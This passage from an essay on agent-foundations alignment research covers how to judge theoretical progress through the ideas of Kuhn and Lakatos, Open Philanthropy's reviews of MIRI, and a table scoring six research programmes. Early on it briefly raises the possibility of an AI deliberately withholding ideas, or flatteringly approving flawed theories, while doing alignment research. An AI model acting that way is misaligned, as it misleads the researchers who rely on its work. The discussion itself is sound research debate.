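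One critic thought Carlsmith had underestimated how much ordinary science relies on concepts. The critic had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The critic thought the smaller number was the time the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells, and that someone had wrongly assumed reabsorption cleared them. To find that mistake, you have to ask whether an experiment measures what the researchers think it measures.

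Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such thoughts, but replied that once an AI had suggested the explanation, people could test it. The critic answered that you can usually check an idea that an AI says is missing, but you can't check its claim that nothing is missing. The critic had already seen language models politely approve of a theory with a serious confusion in it. Carlsmith thought this problem was no worse than getting an AI to suggest better designs for neural networks, as long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas.

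He may be right about alignment research in general, since experiments can check much of it. The critic's objection applies more strongly to foundational theory. If a definition of a goal leaves out something important, every theorem about it can still be correct, and a proof checker such as Lean will accept them. AI systems are therefore likely to help first with precisely stated questions, such as Levine's about Löb's theorem, and last with subsystem alignment. Researchers could catch some of these omissions by testing definitions on trained networks, but only if the definitions apply to those networks.

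Even if AI systems become good at inventing concepts, they may be better at inventing stronger AI. Soares expects them to help with capabilities long before they help with alignment. One reason, given by a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, is that people can ultimately judge capabilities research by things like revenue or chip production, but have to judge alignment research with their own fallible judgement. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable and try again. Ngo's list of the field's current mistakes, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, includes alignment research that closely resembles capabilities work, "especially building automated alignment researchers".

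Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He thinks it is extremely important to restrain the development of more powerful AI, even if people learn to automate alignment research safely.

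## How could one tell that foundational progress is being made?

Somebody has to judge the results of theoretical work, whether people or AI systems do it, and even a correct proof can't establish that its definitions capture agency.

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, explains in *Agent foundations* why he doesn't run experiments to tell whether he is making progress. He thinks agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, and being asked what experiments he plans feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, he considers it far too dangerous to build one just to study it, and he doesn't think today's models display what he wants to understand.

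Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks AI researchers have the opposite task, because they already know the laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) and want to know what will result, such as how many systems will end up seeking power whatever their goals. He therefore thinks he lacks understanding rather than data. He doubts that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper on computation, and notes that theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

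But Altair also says he isn't sure which mathematical objects he should study, and there may not be a single thing to find. A critic commented on the essay that people behave like agents only in some ways, and that a theory of agency should establish which. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models are available for study. If a theory doesn't explain anything about either, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous systems.

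Another reader replied that Galileo, Einstein and others had found important concepts just by thinking. The critic answered that those concepts lasted because scientists then tested them. Altair's own examples support the critic. He mentions cosmologists, who can't experiment on the universe but can observe it. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that faint radiation from the early universe should still fill space, and radio astronomers found it in the 1960s. He also mentions nuclear physicists, who got their first chain reaction mostly right on the first try, but Enrico Fermi's team had measured a series of smaller reactors beforehand. Theorists can manage without experiments on their main subject if their theory predicts something they can observe.

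### Judging a field that has no agreed standards

In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn described what a science is like before it has a paradigm, a shared achievement that shows researchers which problems matter and what counts as solving one. One of his examples was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as leading experimenters and each experimenter had to build up the subject from the beginning. Agent foundations is in a similar state. Kosoy, Wentworth and Garrabrant each start from their own definitions, and solving a problem in one approach does little to solve problems in the others.

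Kuhn's account explains why progress is hard to judge, but it can't show that a paradigm will emerge, since some subjects never get one. Researchers can also agree on a false theory. For much of the eighteenth century, most chemists agreed that materials release a substance called phlogiston when they burn, but no such substance exists.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test that doesn't require agreement, based on how researchers respond when their theory fails. In a progressive programme, the change they make to deal with the failure also predicts new facts, some of which turn out to be true. In a degenerating programme, they only explain the failure away. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where to look and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted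 Neptune's position, proposed another planet, which seemed just as reasonable until astronomers looked for it and never found it.

By this test, some responses to failure in the study of intelligence have been weak. Advising people to choose a reasonable universal machine protects AIXI from dogmatic priors but predicts nothing. People who think neural networks converge on one representation of reality could respond to Gröger and colleagues by claiming only that different networks place the same inputs close together. That would be progress if it let them predict something about networks that nobody has compared yet. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so a funder can't use his test to decide when to give up.

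These ideas suggest six criteria for judging a foundational programme:

- independent researchers adopt its definitions
- its results survive weaker assumptions
- it correctly predicts systems that nobody used in forming the theory
- one account replaces several
- people use it to build or check a real system
- outside experts think well of it

### Definitions and assumptions

A definition counts as foundational progress if people with no stake in it find that they need it. Claude Shannon defined information in 1948 for communications engineers, and biologists and linguists now use his definition for problems of their own. Many people cite Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but nobody uses it to tell which of two language models is more capable, because nobody can calculate it.

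Levine mentions two separate attempts to define the concepts that different minds might share: natural latents, and Sam Eisenstat's "condensation", which concerns how an agent's concepts emerge from its predictions. If both definitions picked out the same concepts, as the early definitions of computation picked out the same functions, that agreement would be better evidence for them than their popularity.

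Lakatos also studied how mathematicians deal with assumptions that turn out to be too strong. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed that other solids with flat faces give the same answer. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. You can keep Euler's rule by excluding hollow cubes, or you can find the step in its proof that fails and look for a more general rule. Mathematicians eventually found one that covers both cases.

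Cifuentes did something similar for the theorems about world models by removing two of their assumptions. The argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility fails this criterion because it no longer holds if an agent can't compare every pair of options.

Solving one of Levine's open problems would test the world-model results further. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an experimenter can ask an agent unlimited questions and learn the exact probability of each response. In practice, an experimenter would see only one choice at a time. If an agent picked a treatment 55% of the time, it would take roughly 400 observed choices to distinguish this from a coin toss with the usual 95% confidence, and a full model requires many such measurements. Levine wants a proof of how many experiments are enough. If the number were extremely large, hardly anyone could use the theorem,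 even though it would still be true.

### Prediction, unification and use

A successful prediction is worth more if it would probably have failed had the theory been wrong. Suppose you give a theory a 10% chance of being right, and it definitely predicts some result. Let q be the chance of getting that result if the theory is wrong. Once the result comes in, your confidence in the theory should be

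$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,q}.$$

One test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts results that would be unlikely if it were false. Suppose you are 10% confident in a theory that predicts a result with certainty, and you then observe that result. If the result had a 90% chance of occurring even if the theory were false, your confidence rises only to 11%, but if that chance was 1%, it rises to 92%. Computational mechanics passes this test because it predicted a particular fractal inside a transformer, which few people would have expected otherwise. The claim that every system maximises some utility function fails because some such function fits any behaviour, so your confidence stays at 10% whatever you observe.

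Logical induction is a good example of one account replacing two. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, describes two earlier methods, one that respected logical relationships between claims and another that learned patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simplest versions of the two seemed incompatible, and trying to combine their advantages led MIRI's researchers to logical induction, which does both.

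It isn't enough to translate one theory into the language of another. Levine compares the economist's picture of an agent, which maximises utility, with one from neuroscience, in which an agent tries to make its predictions come true. In the neuroscientific picture, a goal is a probability distribution g over the observations the agent would like to receive. For example, a creature whose g gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the agent's observations, we can turn this goal into a utility function by setting

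$$u = \sum_t \log g(x_t).$$

Any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten in this way, so the translation by itself predicts nothing new. The two accounts differ because the neuroscientific one gives the agent a separate preference for learning about the world, whereas an ideal utility maximiser values information only for its usefulness. A theory that replaced both would have to predict which agents seek information for its own sake.

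An adviser who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy gave double Q-learning as an example of theory that people have used. Ordinary Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, estimates how good each action is and relies on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Three quarters of the time, at least one estimate will be 1, so the higher one averages 0.5. Double Q-learning picks the action using one set of estimates and values it using another, independent set, which brings the average in this example back to 0. Researchers later applied the method to deep neural networks and got better performance.

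AIXI has had no comparable use. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote in 2017 that two accomplished machine learning researchers had found AIXI inspiring. But he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. Soares replied that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of what he meant by useful basic theory. They are better examples, but their success does little to show which new theories will prove useful.

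### What outside experts concluded

When Open Philanthropy was considering its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it found few people clearly qualified to assess the research. Kuhn's account would lead you to expect this in a field without a paradigm. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about uncertainty about logic, and the fifth was about how a program can reason about programs like itself.

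Four of the results were available as papers. Open Philanthropy had two of its technical advisers, a group that included Christiano and Amodei, review each paper, and it also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

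The reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks much closer to our situation, so their doubts about relevance now matter more than their opinion of the proofs.

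Experts can admire a paper's quality and still doubt its relevance to safety, as the response to the best-received paper shows. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool for reasoning about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The expert called the results an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried them on software that updates itself. One of the funder's advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but considered it less promising than usual for safety because they didn't expect real AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems.

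Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote that this paper had only a 10% chance of a good response from outside reviewers. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found several problems in the proofs of another paper. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. These are only two surprises, but they suggest that MIRI had trouble anticipating how experts in neighbouring fields would judge its work.

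MIRI also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Yudkowsky explained that the ideas eventually used in a safe AI will probably be very simple, and that a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem for years will think, "Oh I could have thought of that". But reviewers would think the same of a trivial idea, so if he is right about good ones, their response isn't evidence either way, and MIRI would need some other sign of progress. Soares hoped that a track record of solving problems would eventually provide one.

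Soares agreed with many of the criticisms. He said the main disagreement was over how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Computer scientists can't settle either question by checking proofs.

Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. The amount is a poor measure of what the funder thought of the research, because it also reflected MIRI's early warnings about alignment, the funder's doubts about its own assessment, and the time MIRI's staff had spent helping with the review.

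In 2017 Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that this kind of theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if the theory matured and people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because other research might make the theory unnecessary, particularly work on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted somebody to fund some of the theory, since a 10% chance seemed worth having and few others would pay for it.

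Dewey counted the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers as evidence against the theory. But he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers championed it, and he recognized that computer scientists could overlook good work too. He gave this possibility limited weight because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely had convinced him of its value, and he had no equivalent evidence for the rest of MIRI's work.

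Later, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy cites this review as a main reason for its three-year, $3.75 million grant to MIRI in 2017. The other reason was that it had made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large grant would look less like an endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. The review is good evidence of logical induction's technical quality, but it is one person's opinion and doesn't resolve the advisers' doubts about deep learning.

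### Tests the programmes set themselves

Wentworth publishes a plan for alignment around the end of each year. In *The Plan* (2023), he hopes first to clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction for interpretability to work reliably on new systems. He would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and point the AI's search process at it. He isn't committed to this exact path, and concentrates on obstacles that he thinks many plans would face.

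Outsiders can't easily judge whether somebody has become less confused, but Wentworth also described a more demanding test. He told a reader that if the research went unexpectedly well, he and Lorell would release a product that controlled an image generator or language model by changing its internals. It would work so much better than writing prompts that the big AI companies would rush to catch up. A year later he reported that natural latents had overcome the main theoretical barrier, how to deal with approximation, and that he was concentrating on putting the theory into practice. In the latest update to *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) writes that the plan itself hasn't changed much, which could mean that he chose a good plan or that he has made little progress on it. A successful product would be better evidence of progress, because customers don't care how elegant the mathematics is, though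 it might succeed for reasons that have little to do with the theory.

The plan also depends on a testable prediction. To redirect an AI's search, you have to find a search process inside the network and a stored goal that you can change. Rohin Shah seriously doubts that the first transformative AI systems will store their goals so explicitly. If interpretability researchers found such goals in capable models, Wentworth's prediction would have passed the kind of test Lakatos wanted.

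Outsiders have examined Wentworth's mathematics more closely than most funders could. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote out formal proofs of several of his theoretical results, and separately criticised his progress, his methods and the work's relevance to alignment. Assessing these separately is more useful than giving an overall verdict, because a theorem can be correct but unimportant.

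Progress on Levine's list of open problems is much easier to judge, because each problem states what a mathematician has to prove. He also suggests small cases to start with. For the problem about recovering world models from limited data, these are worlds with only two variables, where you can calculate exactly which models fit an agent's behaviour. Levine keeps the problems in a public collection and invites readers to submit solutions, corrections and new problems. But the problems rely on definitions chosen in advance, so mathematicians could solve the whole list without learning whether those definitions describe real AI systems. Wentworth's product would test the concepts themselves, but it might take years to produce any result.

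### Six programmes against the criteria

How much each criterion matters depends on what you want from a theory. Rice and Manheim separate the hope of clearing up confusion from that of predicting any AI system. If you want only clearer concepts, the most important criteria are whether others adopt the definitions and whether one account replaces several, while prediction and use matter most if you want to vet whatever companies build. The marks below are judgements about results published by October 2026, and "partly" covers both incomplete successes and mixed evidence.

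| | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism | World-model theorems | Natural latents | Singular learning theory | Computational mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Others adopt the definitions** | Partly: Appel and Kosoy borrowed its market | Partly: a mentoring group built an agent with it | Yes: Cifuentes extended them | Partly: condensation is an alternative | Yes: several groups estimate λ | Yes: reinforcement learning researchers reached the same idea |
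| **Results survive weaker assumptions** | No: guarantees cover only the long run | Yes: no hypothesis has to describe the whole world | Yes: they now cover agents with partial information | Yes: approximate conditions are enough | Partly: the link to gradient descent is unproven | Partly: tests still need a known hidden process |
| **Predicts new systems** | No: it sets a standard for reasoning | No: it has no bounds for trained networks | Partly: the method worked on imperfect agents in a toy world | Not yet: evidence of shared concepts is disputed | Partly: λ revealed stages but its falls were unexplained | Yes: it predicted the fractal |
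| **Replaces several accounts** | Yes: it joined two separate methods | Partly: ordinary Bayesian updating is a special case | Partly: new goals and changed conditions need separate theorems | Partly: it improved on Wentworth's earlier mathematics | Yes: it covers models that simple parameter counts misjudge | Partly: it covers prediction but not goals |
| **Helps build or check real systems** | No: the algorithm is far too slow | No: tests cover only small problems | No: the main test had 20 states | Not yet: Wentworth's product would be a test | Partly: it helps researchers study small language models | Not yet: nobody can calculate the right beliefs for internet text |
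| **Outside experts approve** | Partly: one leading researcher was very positive | Unclear: an outside review explains the agenda more than it tests it | Partly: Levine chose them for his survey | Partly: outsiders proved some results and doubted their relevance | Partly: Ji and colleagues found it useful but questioned the explanation | Unclear: it has had no review like MIRI's |
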